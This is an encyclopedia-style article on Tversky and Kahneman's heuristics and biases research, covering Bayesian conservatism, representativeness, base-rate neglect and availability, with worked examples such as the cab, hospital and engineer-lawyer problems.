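# Heuristics and Biases in Judgment under Uncertainty: Tversky and Kahneman's Framework and Its Use in Explaining False Beliefs

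## How people were thought to judge odds before 1971

Heuristics and biases is a research programme in psychology on how people judge what is probable, frequent or large when they cannot know for certain. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, psychologists at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, started it with a series of papers between 1971 and 1974. They proposed that people answer hard questions about probability using a few mental shortcuts, or heuristics, which usually work well enough but go wrong in predictable directions. The programme spread into economics, law and medicine, and Kahneman won the Nobel Prize in economics in 2002. Other researchers used the same shortcuts to explain why people hold false beliefs about risks, chance, social groups, news and conspiracies.

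In the 1960s, the prevailing view among experimenters was that ordinary people handle uncertain evidence rather well, if too cautiously. The heuristics and biases programme began as an attack on this view. Both the programme and the earlier research judged people by comparing their answers with correct ones, and most of the correct answers come from four rules of probability and statistics.

### The four rules

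Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a belief should change when new evidence arrives. In its odds form it reads:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the belief is true, divided by its probability if the belief is false. Benjamin's *Errors in probabilistic reasoning and judgment biases* (2019) repeats an example from Ward Edwards, the psychologist who did most to bring Bayes' rule into the laboratory. Two urns hold millions of poker chips. One is 70% red and 30% blue, and the other is 70% blue and 30% red. Someone picks an urn at random, draws twelve chips and gets eight red and four blue. The odds that it is the mostly red urn start at 1 to 1. A red chip is 7/3 times as likely to come from that urn (0.7/0.3), so each red chip multiplies the odds by 7/3, and each blue chip divides them by the same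 amount. The four blue chips cancel four of the red ones, and the remaining four red chips bring the odds to (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, which is a probability of 97%.

The strength of the evidence here depends only on how many more red chips than blue are drawn, so two reds out of two are exactly as strong as 51 out of 100. The final odds also depend on the starting odds. If the person choosing the urn takes the mostly red one only one time in ten, the same twelve chips leave odds of about 3.3 to 1, or 77%, that the urn is the mostly red one. In everyday problems, the starting odds are given by the base rate, meaning how common a category is before any evidence about the particular case.

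A second rule is that small samples tend to stray further from the average than large ones. The share of heads in n tosses of a fair coin has a standard deviation (its typical distance from one half) of 0.5/√n, which is 25 percentage points for four tosses and 11 for twenty. The chance that at least three-quarters of the tosses come up heads is 31% with four tosses and 2% with twenty.

Regression toward the mean is the least intuitive of the four. Tversky and Kahneman (1974) illustrate it in *Judgment under uncertainty* with children who take two equivalent versions of an aptitude test. Suppose scores on both versions average 100 with the same spread, and the correlation between them is 0.8. Children who averaged 130 on the first version will average about 100 + 0.8 × 30, or 124, on the second. Their average falls without any change in the children, because the top group on any one test includes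 some who were lucky that day, and the luck does not carry over. For the same reason, the worst scorers will on average improve.

Finally, a conjunction (a statement that joins two claims with "and") cannot be more probable than either of its parts. If it rains on 120 days of the year, there cannot be more than 120 days with both rain and gales. A person who ranks "rain and gales" as more probable than "rain" has made an error, however often either occurs. By contrast, an experimenter can show that someone misused Bayes' rule only by using the right odds and likelihood ratio.

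### The mind as an intuitive statistician

In 1967 the psychologists Peterson and Beach reviewed 110 articles on how well people's untrained judgments agree with rules like these. Lejarraga and Hertwig (2021), in *How Experimental Methods Shaped Views on Human Competence and Rationality*, counted 164 experiments in the articles they could still find. The participants had estimated averages, spreads and correlations, judged the probability of compound events, and revised their opinions as evidence came in. Peterson and Beach found the agreement close enough to conclude that probability theory and statistics could serve "as the basis for psychological models" of inference. They wrote that people must gamble on imperfect information and that "man gambles well." They described the mind as an intuitive statistician, a phrase that the psychologist Egon Brunswik had coined for the perceptual system,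 which estimates the size or distance of an object from unreliable cues.

This claim was about people's answers and said little about how they reached them. For example, a formula based on squared deviations was thought to predict a person's judgment of how spread out some numbers are. As the psychologist McKenzie points out in a 2005 review, nobody in the 1960s supposed that the person was doing that calculation in their head.

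Edwards reported the main exception to these favorable findings. At the University of Michigan, he and his colleagues gave people a version of the urn problem with two bookbags of poker chips, one of them mostly red. A coin toss picked the bag. Participants saw twelve chips, one at a time, and after each one restated the probability that the bag was the mostly red one. After the twelfth they learned which bag it was, and the procedure began again with new proportions. One participant might give hundreds of estimates, in some studies by dividing a hundred washers between two pegs.

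People revised their estimates in the right direction but by too little. On the problem with eight red chips and four blue, Edwards reported that most people say 70% or 80%, when the correct answer is 97%. He named this pattern conservatism. In *Conservatism in human information processing* (1968), he estimated that people need two to five observations to change their opinions as much as one observation should. The answer of 70% fits this estimate, because it corresponds to odds of 7 to 3, which a single surplus red chip would justify, and the participants had four.

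Edwards thought the main cause of conservatism was "misaggregation", meaning that people read each chip correctly but cannot combine it properly with the others. Phillips and Edwards (1966) had run three experiments under varied conditions in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*. Conservatism shrank when each chip was less informative, but changing the starting probabilities or adding more data made no difference.

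Later work has mostly supported the finding, but not all of the explanation. Benjamin pooled 147 problems from 14 papers, all with even starting odds, and estimated the power to which people in effect raise the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule requires a power of 1, and the estimate was 0.20. In the experiments that paid participants for accuracy it was 0.38, which would produce an answer of about 79% on the urn problem. People also inferred too little from a single chip, where there is nothing to combine, with an average power of 0.70. That shortfall is much smaller, so misaggregation may well explain most of the conservatism, but it cannot explain all of it. Benjamin also found that conservatism grows with the size of the sample, contrary to Phillips and Edwards. In the problems he pooled, people saw the whole sample at once, which may explain the difference.

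Conservatism does not appear in every experiment. *Fooling Yourself* (2026), an experiment on how narratives shape beliefs, found that participants overreacted to informative signals in all three versions of the experiment, when each signal should have multiplied the odds by only 1.5. Participants also let their earlier beliefs drift back toward even odds. The overreaction is easier to reconcile with conservatism because Phillips and Edwards had already found that conservatism faded as the evidence got weaker. Conservatism best describes underreaction to strong evidence.

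### What Tversky and Kahneman put in its place

Tversky knew this research first-hand because he had been a postdoctoral fellow in Edwards's laboratory. When he presented it at a seminar in Jerusalem, Kahneman did not believe it. In a later interview quoted by Lejarraga and Hertwig, Kahneman explained that "I knew I was a lousy intuitive statistician" and that he did not think he was stupider than anyone else.

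Tversky and Kahneman dropped the idea that people do roughly what the formulas require. By 1972 they were writing that man "is not Bayesian at all." Their 1974 article, which gathered the early results under three heuristics, explains the alternative by comparing probability with distance. People judge an object's distance partly by how sharply they see it, and the sharper it looks, the nearer it seems. The rule has some validity because the more distant objects in any one scene do look more blurred. But haze also blurs things, so people who rely on sharpness overestimate distances on hazy days and underestimate them on very clear days. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people judge probability in the same way, by relying on something easy to sense that usually goes along with probability, and that people err when it doesn't.

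Brunswik had also started from the perception of distance and thought the cues unreliable. The disagreement is over what that unreliability implies. Peterson and Beach considered the formulas a fair first description of human judgment, with conservatism as a correction. Tversky and Kahneman used the formulas only to score people's answers, and thought the reasoning behind those answers had to be explained some other way.

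Tversky and Kahneman still mention conservatism, the finding that people underestimate the impact of evidence in urn problems. It is compatible with their claim that people neglect base rates because, as Benjamin shows, a person can give too little weight to both the new evidence and the starting odds. Nonetheless, the general view of human competence turned from favourable to bleak within about seven years, which Lejarraga and Hertwig attribute largely to a change in how psychologists ran their experiments.

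### Shortcut, error and standard

A heuristic is a mental shortcut that replaces a hard judgment with an easier one. A bias is a systematic error in a predictable direction, measured against a stated standard. For example, people judge how near an object is by how sharp it looks. This heuristic leads them to overestimate distances in haze, a bias that can be checked with a tape measure. The heuristic is not itself a mistake, since it gives good answers on an ordinary day. A single wild guess in haze would not be a bias either, unless other people's guesses erred in the same direction.

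Probabilities often cannot be measured directly. In *On the study of statistical intuitions*, Kahneman and Tversky (1982) count an answer as an error when it conflicts with an established fact or an accepted rule of arithmetic, logic or statistics. They add that an apparent conflict may only mean that the participant misunderstood the question or the investigator misread the answer.

The investigator can also judge people's answers by the wrong standard. In a problem that Tversky and Kahneman made famous, 85% of a city's cabs are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness who identified colours correctly 80% of the time in a court's test says that the cab in a hit-and-run was Blue. The starting odds for Blue are 15 to 85 and the likelihood ratio is 80 to 20, so the odds become 60 to 85, a probability of 41%. The median participant said 80%. But as McKenzie recounts, the psychologist Birnbaum objected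 in 1983 that this calculation assumes the witness behaves the same way in the street, where most cabs are Green, as in the test, where the colours were equally common. A witness who allowed for the mix of cabs to be right as often as possible would say "Blue" only on strong evidence. The correct answer would then be 82%, close to the median answer. McKenzie treats the original calculation as one of several defensible ones.

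A clear error does not show whether the person knows the rule they broke. Kahneman and Tversky describe asking squash players whether the better player should prefer a game to 9 points or to 15. Most said it made no difference. When they heard the argument that upsets are rarer in longer games, nearly all accepted it at once and admitted their mistake. They had understood the rule about sample size but had not seen that a squash game is a sample. Kahneman and Tversky call this an error of application, and distinguish it from an error of comprehension, in which the person does not accept the rule at all.

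A collection of such errors also cannot show how often the shortcut misleads people in ordinary life. McKenzie notes that the programme's method is to build problems in which the shortcut and the rule give different answers, which is a sensible way to find out which one people use.

### From errors to false beliefs

A false belief about vaccines or immigration may last for years, much longer than a wrong answer to a puzzle about cabs. The political scientists Flynn, Nyhan and Reifler, in *The Nature and Origins of Misperceptions* (2017), define a misperception as a belief about a matter of fact that is false or contradicts the best publicly available evidence. The belief that weapons of mass destruction were found in Iraq after the 2003 invasion is false. The belief that Saddam Hussein hid or destroyed them beforehand is unsupported, so it also counts as a misperception. Misperception differs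 from ignorance, which is having no belief on the matter, and people may be quite sure of their misperceptions.

Surveys are worse at telling false beliefs from guesses than their headlines suggest. Graham (2023), in *Measuring Misperceptions?*, put the same questions to the same people twice, in five surveys on topics from government budgets to COVID-19. People who had been 100% certain of a correct answer gave it an average probability of about 0.95 the second time, compared with only about 0.75 for those who had been 100% certain of a wrong answer. Graham concludes that most of those who had been certain of a wrong answer were guessing from something they half-remembered, and had no settled conviction to explain.

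Misperceptions can also arise without a faulty shortcut. Flynn and colleagues write that some come from people's own mistaken inferences and others from outside sources such as media coverage, and they think political misperceptions come mostly from reasoning toward a conclusion that a person already wants to reach. To explain a false belief by a shortcut, researchers therefore need to show that people really hold the belief and that it is wrong by a standard that fits the question. They also need to show that changing what the shortcut relies on, such as how easily examples come to mind, changes the belief in the predicted direction while the relevant evidence stays the same. Finally, they need to rule out that misleading information, wishful thinking or a misread question would have produced the same result.

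## Representativeness, 1971–1973

Representativeness was the first of the three shortcuts that Tversky and Kahneman proposed. People who rely on it judge how probable something is by how closely it resembles a typical case or the process that produced it. In their 1974 article, Tversky and Kahneman illustrate it with Steve, a shy, tidy man with a passion for detail. Steve sounds like a librarian, so people who go by resemblance will think he probably is one, although there are far more farmers than librarians. The shortcut often works because likely outcomes often look typical. It fails when something affects the probability but not the resemblance, such as the number of farmers, the size of a sample or the reliability of a description. Tversky and Kahneman looked for such failures in three papers.

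### Psychologists and the small repeat study

Tversky and Kahneman's first subjects were research psychologists, who knew some statistics. For *Belief in the law of small numbers* (1971), they handed out a questionnaire at meetings of the Mathematical Psychology Group and the American Psychological Association. It described an experiment on 20 subjects that had confirmed the respondent's theory with a statistically significant result (z = 2.23), meaning one that chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time. Respondents estimated the probability that a further group of 10 subjects, analysed separately, would also give a significant result. Their median estimate was 85%. The right answer is about 48%, and only 9 of the 84 respondents gave a figure between 40% and 60%.

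The z value measures how far a result lies from zero, in units of its expected chance variation, and for a given effect it grows with the square root of the sample size. If the first experiment measured the effect exactly, a group half as large would give an average z of 2.23/√2, or 1.58. This is just below 1.645, the cut-off for a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction, so the chance of a significant second result is 47%. Allowing for uncertainty about the true size of the effect raises the chance to 48%, and a researcher who had reason to doubt the theory beforehand should estimate a lower chance.

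Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people expect any random sample to closely resemble the population it comes from. The law of large numbers guarantees this for very large samples. They used the term "law of small numbers" for the mistaken belief that the law applies to small samples too.

Researchers who hold this belief look for explanations of differences that are due to chance. Another question described a doctoral student who had tested 40 animals and found one surprising, highly significant effect. Of 75 respondents, 66 wanted the student to repeat the study before publishing, and the median recommendation was to use 20 animals. Tversky and Kahneman then asked what the student should do if the repeat with 20 animals found the effect again at two-thirds the size, which was not significant by itself. The most popular answer, with 30 votes, was to try to explain the difference between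 the two groups. But chance easily produces a difference that small, and the second study had made the effect more credible.

Tversky and Kahneman did not claim that their two audiences were typical of psychologists, though the median answers hardly differed between them. Published research was consistent with their results. In 1962 the psychologist Jacob Cohen had reviewed a volume of a leading psychology journal and found that the studies had, on average, a 48% chance of detecting an effect of medium size. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that researchers guess the size of an effect and pick a sample just large enough to make an effect of that size significant. If the guess is right, about half of such samples will still show an effect smaller than the true one, and the result will not be significant.

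### The population and the process

In *Subjective Probability*, Kahneman and Tversky (1972) named this shortcut representativeness. People who use it judge a sample or event to be probable to the degree that it is "similar in essential properties to its parent population" and "reflects the salient features of the process by which it is generated." Most of the evidence came from about 1,500 Israeli high-school students aged 15 to 18, who each answered a few short questions in class.

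To test whether people judge a sample by how closely it resembles its population, Kahneman and Tversky told students that 72 of a city's families with six children had the exact birth order GBGBBG, where G is a girl and B is a boy. They then asked how many had the order BGBBBB. Each order has about a 1 in 64 chance, so the best estimate is about 72. The median estimate was 30, and 75 of the 92 students thought the second order was rarer. Kahneman and Tversky argued that it seemed rarer because five boys and one girl do not resemble a population that is half female.

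The same students also thought BBBGGG was rarer than GBBGBG, although both have three boys and three girls. This supports the second part of the definition, since BBBGGG looks too orderly to be random. It also answers the objection that students produced the first result by ignoring birth order and comparing all families with five boys to all families with three boys. Students who ignored order would have given BBBGGG and GBBGBG the same estimate.

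Another problem is less convincing. Kahneman and Tversky described a game in which 20 marbles are distributed at random among five children. They asked whether many rounds would produce more results of "type I", in which the children get 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3 marbles, or of "type II", in which each gets 4. Of 52 students, 36 chose type I, although the even split is 1.25 times as likely as that particular uneven one. But there are 20 ways for one child to get 5, another 3 and the rest 4, and together they are 16 times as likely as the even split. Kahneman and Tversky noticed that the students seemed to be comparing whole classes of results and counted this as a mistake. The word "type" suggests that comparison, though, and if the question is read that way, the majority was right.

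The gambler's fallacy, the belief that after a run of one outcome the other is due, follows from the second part of the definition. People think of chance as fair but irregular, so they expect even a short stretch of a random sequence to contain the outcomes in roughly the right proportions and in no obvious order. Kahneman and Tversky call this local representativeness. A gambler who has seen red come up many times in a row at roulette feels that black is due because black would make the sequence look more like the product of a fair wheel.

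Earlier results do not affect later spins of a roulette wheel or tosses of a coin. After ten heads in a row, the best guess for the next thousand tosses of a fair coin is 500 heads, which brings the total to 510 out of 1,010, or 50.5%. The later tosses dilute the early surplus but do not cancel it. In an example from the 1971 paper, the average IQ in a city is 100, and the first child in a random sample of 50 has an IQ of 150. The expected average for the whole sample is 101, because the other 49 children are still expected to average 100. Tversky and Kahneman report that a surprisingly large number of people still say 100, as if the other children's scores would offset the first child's.

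In *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples* (2017), Benjamin, Moore and Rabin confirmed in experiments with paid participants that people exaggerated the chance that a short sequence of coin flips would be balanced between heads and tails.

This belief can make random events look planned. Kahneman and Tversky mention the heavy bombing of London in the Second World War, when many people thought the bombs could not be falling at random because some districts took several hits and others none. Analysts later divided South London into small areas of equal size and found that the number of hits in each closely matched what random bombing would produce. Local representativeness would explain the Londoners' mistake, but nobody had tested whether it was the cause.

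### Ignoring the size of the sample

Sixty boys in a hundred births resemble the general population as much as 600 in a thousand do. If people judge by resemblance, they should think the two equally likely, although the second is far rarer. Kahneman and Tversky asked separate groups of students to imagine a region with 10, 100 or 1,000 births a day, and to estimate the percentage of days on which the share of boys would fall in each of eleven ranges. The correct answer for the 45–55% range is about a quarter of days with ten births (when exactly five are boys) and 99.8% of days with a thousand. The students' median answers were nearly the same for all three sizes. Even for ten births, their estimates were too spread out, about as spread out as the true distribution for samples of five. Students also ignored sample size when they judged the average height of groups of men.

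This result may depend on the format. Kahneman and Tversky used the same eleven ranges for every sample size, and they allowed that size might have some effect if the number of ranges varied or if the samples were small enough for people to count the possibilities. The paid experiments by Benjamin and colleagues support the original finding for large samples, since participants underestimated how likely these were to come out close to half heads.

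Kahneman and Tversky then asked 97 Stanford undergraduates with no background in statistics a more direct question, and paid them extra for a correct answer. A town has two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and the other with about 15. Over a year, each hospital records the days on which more than 60% of the babies are boys. Which hospital records more such days? Half the students answered this version, and the other half answered one about days with less than 60% boys, for which the larger hospital is the right answer.

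| Answer | Days with more than 60% boys | Days with less than 60% boys |
|---|---|---|
| Larger hospital | 12 | 9 (correct) |
| Smaller hospital | 10 (correct) | 11 |
| About the same | 28 | 25 |

The small hospital should have about 55 days a year with more than 60% boys and the large one about 25. In both versions, most students thought there would be no difference, and the rest did no better than chance. The problem became famous through the 1974 article, in which Tversky and Kahneman printed only the first version but gave the combined totals for both (21, 21 and 53). The 21 students listed there as choosing the smaller hospital include 11 who answered the second version, for which that choice was wrong.

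Sample size matters in Edwards's bookbag experiments too, and Kahneman and Tversky thought their results undermined his view that people reason correctly but too cautiously. They gave students ten versions of his problem using decks of cards marked X or O. In every version, the median estimate of the probability that the cards came from the mostly-X deck was close to the share of Xs in the sample. Students found five Xs and one O more convincing than 40 Xs and 20 Os, though the second sample is much stronger evidence. Caution alone cannot explain this, because a cautious person who otherwise followed Bayes' rule would still put the samples in the right order. The students' answers also ignored the make-up of the decks. When four cards out of six are Xs, the odds in favour of the mostly-X deck should be 25 to 1 if the decks are five-sixths one letter, but only 4 to 1 if they are two-thirds.

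Training in statistics did not prevent the error. Kahneman and Tversky asked 115 University of Michigan students, all of whom had taken a statistics course, for the odds that a sample came from a population of men rather than women. The students' median odds were 8 to 1 for a single person 5 feet 10 inches tall and 2.5 to 1 for six people averaging 5 feet 8 inches. The published paper gives the correct odds as 16 to 1 and 29 to 1, but the heights and spread stated in the problem give about 18 to 1 and 317 to 1, so the students were even further off than the paper reports.

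### Tom W., the engineers and the lawyers

In *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973), Kahneman and Tversky turned from judgments about coins and samples to judgments about individual people. Their best-known example is a sketch of Tom W., who is intelligent but not very creative, likes order, makes corny puns, and has little sympathy for others. One group of 65 people ranked nine fields of graduate study by how similar Tom was to the typical student in each. Another 69 people, who had not read the sketch, estimated the percentage of graduate students in each field. A third group, 114 graduate students in psychology, ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them. These students knew that a psychologist had written the sketch when Tom was in high school, based on projective tests, which interpret responses to ambiguous material such as inkblots.

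The likelihood rankings correlated 0.97 with the similarity rankings and −0.65 with the estimated size of the fields. More than 95% of the psychology students thought Tom more likely to be in computer science than in the humanities or education, though the estimates put computer science at 7% of all graduate students and the humanities and education at 20%. The sketch would have to fit computer scientists about three times as often as humanities and education students to cancel this difference. An accurate sketch might do that, but the psychology students thought that predictions based on projective tests would be right only 23% of the time, so they had little reason to rely on the sketch.

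Kahneman and Tversky (1972) describe a follow-up in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, an earlier version of the paper issued as a research report. They told the same students that Tom was in fact training to teach disabled children and asked them to explain his choice. Only 24% mentioned that the sketch might be inaccurate. Most of the explanations were based on something in the sketch that fit the new facts, such as Tom's deep moral sense.

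The engineer-lawyer problem is a stricter test of whether people use base rates, because the participants knew the exact rates. Kahneman and Tversky told 85 people that psychologists had written short descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and that the five descriptions they would read were chosen at random from these 100. Another 86 people read the same descriptions but were told that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. One described Jack, a careful, conservative man of 45 who is uninterested in politics and enjoys carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles. Participants estimated the probability that each man was an engineer.

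Suppose Jack's description fits engineers four times as often as lawyers. With 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, the odds that he is an engineer are 30/70 × 4, or about 1.7 to 1, a probability of 63%. With 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, they are 70/30 × 4, or about 9.3 to 1, a probability of 90%. The second odds are (70/30) ÷ (30/70) = 5.44 times the first. This factor is the same for any likelihood ratio, because the ratio multiplies both odds and cancels out. Kahneman and Tversky could therefore calculate how much the two groups' odds should differ without knowing how informative each description was.

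The average answer was 50% in the group with few engineers and 55% in the group with many. The odds therefore rose from 1 to about 1.2, when they should have risen to 5.44, which would have put the second group's answer at 84%. Participants correctly answered 30% or 70%, depending on their group, for a man they knew nothing about. They also read about Dick, a married man of 30 with high ability and well-liked colleagues. Kahneman and Tversky had written this description to give no clue to his profession. The median answer for Dick was 50% in both groups, as though the uninformative description had cancelled the base rate.

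The 1972 report includes an early version of the cab problem, with the colours reversed so that 85% of the cabs are Blue and the witness says Green. The answers follow the same pattern. Kahneman and Tversky found that people who had not heard about the witness gave a median probability of 80% that the cab was Blue, while those who had heard gave 20%. The standard calculation from Bayes' rule gives 59% for the second group.

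### Predictions as extreme as the evidence

Judging by resemblance should cause a similar error when people predict a number. When the evidence is weak, the best prediction is close to the average, for the same reason that the top scorers on one test tend to do less well on the next. If the correlation between an interview and later grades is 0.3, the best prediction for a candidate whose interview is two standard deviations above average is a grade only 0.6 standard deviations above average. A person who predicts by representativeness will choose a grade as far above average as the interview.

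Kahneman and Tversky asked one group to judge how impressive a counsellor's descriptions of college freshmen were compared with those of the whole class, and another group to predict where the students' grades would rank. Because the descriptions were an imperfect guide to grades, the predictions should have varied much less than the evaluations. But the standard deviations were 24.0 and 25.7 percentile points in one study and 21.4 and 22.2 in another. With only 36 to 63 people in each group, a small difference could easily have been missed. However, if the descriptions had a correlation of 0.5 with grades, sensible predictions would have had half the spread of the evaluations, a much larger difference than either study found.

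People make some allowance for the weakness of evidence when it seems to be about something other than what they are predicting. In a further experiment, participants predicted the grade averages of ten students, each from a single score. One group believed that the score was the student's rank in actual grades, another that it came from an unreliable test of "mental concentration", and a third that it came from a test of humour. The first two groups made almost identical predictions. The humour group's predictions were less extreme, though still more extreme than a weak predictor of grades would justify. Participants apparently equated mental concentration with academic ability and ignored the warning that a bad night's sleep could change the score.

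The error also appeared outside the laboratory. Experienced officers on an Israeli army selection board predicted the final grades of more than 200 candidates for officer training. They knew from research that the correlation between such predictions and actual grades was only about 0.2 to 0.4. Yet the distribution of their predictions almost exactly matched that of the actual grades, except that they predicted too few failures.

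People who do not expect regression are likely to invent a cause for it when they see it. Kahneman and Tversky reported that flight school instructors had told one of them that praising a pilot for an excellent manoeuvre usually made the next one worse, contrary to what psychologists had taught. A pilot who has just flown exceptionally well will usually do less well next time, whatever the instructor says. When Kahneman and Tversky described the problem to their psychology graduate students, none of them thought of regression. The instructors had formed a false belief about praise from their own accurate observations. The story is good evidence that people misread regression, but only weak evidence that representativeness is the reason.

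Kahneman and Tversky also found that people can be more confident in their predictions when they have less useful information. Participants predicted grades from two pairs of aptitude tests, knowing that all four tests were equally good predictors. They were more confident with the pair whose scores usually agreed, but the other pair allows better predictions because its tests repeat less of the same information. Kahneman and Tversky called this unjustified confidence the illusion of validity.

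### How far people neglect base rates

In their 1973 paper, Kahneman and Tversky were more cautious about base rates than the paper's reputation suggests. The five-point difference between the two groups judging engineers and lawyers was small but statistically significant. Kahneman and Tversky also expected base rates to have more influence when the rates were extreme, or when a cut-off on a single scale defined the outcome, as with winning a fellowship. In 1974, however, they wrote that the two groups gave "essentially the same probability judgments".

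The engineers-and-lawyers problem has a further weakness, because the 70/30 split is relevant only if the descriptions were drawn at random from the 100. Kahneman and Tversky had written them to fit stereotypes, or in Dick's case to fit none. Participants who suspected this would have been right to discount the split. Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988), in *Presentation and Content*, repeated the experiment with 97 students at the University of Constance. Half of them read that the descriptions were a random selection, as in the original. The others watched ten sheets of paper, three or seven of them marked E for engineer, being put into an urn, and then drew one themselves. The students could not tell that all ten sheets in an urn carried the same description.

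Moving from the low to the high base rate raised the average answer by 9.8 points among students who had only read about the random selection, and by 17.3 points among those who had drawn the sheets. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the base rate and 1 means following Bayes' rule, Gigerenzer and colleagues scored the two groups at 0.35 and 0.63. The groups differed most on Dick. Students who had only read about the selection gave 60% for the low base rate and 61% for the high one, while those who drew the sheets gave 56% and 73%. In a second experiment, which used a problem of the same form about soccer, the students' answers were indistinguishable from those given by Bayes' rule.

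By 1996 there were enough studies of this kind for a general critique. Koehler (1996) reviewed the literature in *The base rate fallacy reconsidered* and concluded that "we have been oversold on the base rate fallacy". Koehler argued that people almost always use base rates to some degree, and that the degree depends on the task. They use them more when they have learned them from experience, when the problem can be put in terms of frequencies, and when the base rate is reliable and more informative than the facts of the case.

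Koehler also objected to using Bayes' rule as the standard, because it gives a single right answer only if the stated base rate applies to the case. In real life, it's often unclear which base rate does. Gigerenzer and colleagues give the example of guessing the profession of a 50-year-old man at a dean's birthday party. The national distribution of occupations is a poor starting point because the guests are not a random sample of the country. Koehler thought psychologists should study how people use the ambiguous and unreliable base rates they meet outside the laboratory, not only the exact ones experimenters supply.

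In *Throwing out the baby with the bathwater?*, the defenders Thomsen and Borgida (1996) found Koehler's review persuasive but thought he might have overstated his case. They wanted to keep both laboratory experiments and the Bayesian standard. Both sides could be right about the Constance results, because a score of 0.35 refutes the claim that people ignore base rates but is still far from what Bayes' rule requires.

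The original experiments show that a description can greatly reduce the influence of a base rate, but it is too strong to say that people ignore the base rate. Howe, Perfors and colleagues (2022), in *Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning*, summarise later research as showing that people tend to give too little weight to both the base rate and the new evidence, by amounts that vary with the person and the situation. Explaining a particular false belief by base-rate neglect therefore requires measuring how much weight people gave the base rate in that case.

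## Availability, from word counts in 1973 to causes of death

People sometimes judge how frequent or probable something is by how easily instances come to mind, a second shortcut that Tversky and Kahneman called availability. Without a typical case for comparison, for example, someone might estimate how common divorce is in their town by thinking of acquaintances who have divorced. Tversky and Kahneman tested the idea in *Availability* (1973), in ten studies with about 1,500 people.

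### Ease of recall as a sign of frequency

People remember things they meet often more easily, because repetition strengthens the links between ideas. People who rely on availability infer the reverse, that whatever comes to mind easily must be common. They are usually right. A birdwatcher who can recall dozens of sparrows and one eagle has good reason to think sparrows are more common. But other things besides frequency make a memory easy to retrieve. An eagle is more striking than a sparrow, and a famous name is easier to remember than an obscure one. People who judge frequency by ease of recall will therefore overestimate how common something is when it is memorable for another reason.

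The shortcut saves little effort unless people can tell how easy it is to list instances without listing them all. Tversky and Kahneman first checked that people can do this. They showed 42 people grids of nine letters and gave them seven seconds to estimate how many words they could make from each grid in two minutes. For other grids, the same people wrote down as many words as they could. On average, people found 1.3 words in XUZONLCJM and 22.4 in TAPCERHOB, and the average estimates were 4.9 and 16.0. Over 16 grids, the correlation between estimates and words produced was 0.96. Another 28 people did the same with categories such as four-legged animals and cities beginning with F, and the correlation was 0.93.

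Both correlations compare group averages, because for each problem half the participants estimated and the other half produced words. People in general evidently know which problems are harder, but the correlations don't measure how well any one person can judge their own memory.

### Letters, paths and committees

In the best-known study, Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether K, L, N, R and V each appear more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place. Words that start with K are easier to think of than words with K in third place, but a typical text has about twice as many words with K in third place. 105 participants chose the first position for most of the letters, and 47 chose the third. The median participant thought each letter was twice as common in first place as in third. In another version of the study, paying people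 for accuracy made no difference.

In the word count that Tversky and Kahneman used, only eight consonants are more common as the third letter of a word than as the first, and they chose their five letters from these eight. Someone who assumed that consonants are more common as the first letter would be right about most consonants but wrong about all five in the study. The result therefore shows an error about these five letters, and later studies examined how well people judge letters in general.

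In other problems, participants could not have learned the answer from experience. For one of these, Tversky and Kahneman drew a pattern with three rows of eight Xs and another with nine rows of two Xs. A path runs from the top row to the bottom and passes through one X in each row. Each pattern has 512 paths (8³ and 2⁹), but 46 of 54 people saw more paths in the first. The median estimates were 40 for the first pattern and 18 for the second. Tversky and Kahneman explained that the paths in the first pattern are shorter and easier to tell apart, and that eight of them (the columns) are visible at a glance.

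They also asked how many different committees of a given size ten people can form. Choosing two people to serve leaves eight who do not, so there are as many possible committees of eight as of two, 45 of each. Committees of two are easier to imagine, because ten people split into five separate pairs, while any two committees of eight share at least six members. The 118 participants gave lower estimates for larger committees. In their 1974 article, Tversky and Kahneman reported median estimates of about 70 for committees of two and 20 for committees of eight. Another 178 people made the same error when estimating how many ways a bus could stop at a given number of ten stations. People underestimated nearly all of these totals. They also underestimated the product of the numbers from 1 to 8, a problem that the 1974 article reused to illustrate anchoring.

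Tversky and Kahneman used a pair of problems to test whether wording determines which shortcut people use. In the first, participants saw six rows, each containing five Xs and one O, and estimated what percentage of top-to-bottom paths contained each possible mix of symbols. Of the 46,656 paths, 15,625 consist of six Xs and 18,750 of five Xs and one O. An all-X path is the easiest to construct because an X is easier to find than an O in every row, and 54 of 73 participants thought such paths were the most numerous. Tversky and Kahneman then promised 50 Stanford undergraduates a dollar for the right answer, and 38 made the same mistake.

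The second problem has the same mathematics. Six players each draw a card from a deck in which five-sixths of the cards are marked X and the rest O. In this version, 71 of 82 people correctly judged that five Xs and one O would come up more often than six Xs. Tversky and Kahneman had predicted the reversal. They expected people to go by availability in the diagram problem, because the diagram draws attention to individual paths, and by representativeness in the card problem, because five Xs and one O exactly match the stated proportion. This is good evidence that people can switch between the two shortcuts. It gives less guidance about everyday questions, which often bring to mind both individual cases and general features.

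### Famous names and illusory correlations

Tversky and Kahneman next studied judgments about lists of names that people had just heard. They recorded four lists of 39 names, read out one every two seconds. Two lists had 19 famous women, such as Elizabeth Taylor, and 20 less famous men, and the other two had 19 famous men and 20 less famous women. One group of 86 people wrote down the names they could remember, on average 12.3 of the famous names and 8.4 of the others. Another 99 people judged whether the list had more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

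Tversky and Kahneman also used availability to explain illusory correlation, the belief that two things go together more often than they do. The psychologist Loren Chapman had shown people pairs of words, each pair equally often, after warning them that they would have to report the frequencies. People still reported that "lion" had appeared with "tiger" more often than with "eggs". Loren and Jean Chapman then gave untrained people drawings by imaginary patients, together with the patients' diagnoses. The drawings and diagnoses were unrelated, but participants reported that suspicious patients tended to draw peculiar eyes. Much of what they reported matched the unproven lore that clinicians used to interpret such drawings. The belief persisted even when the Chapmans made the true correlation negative.

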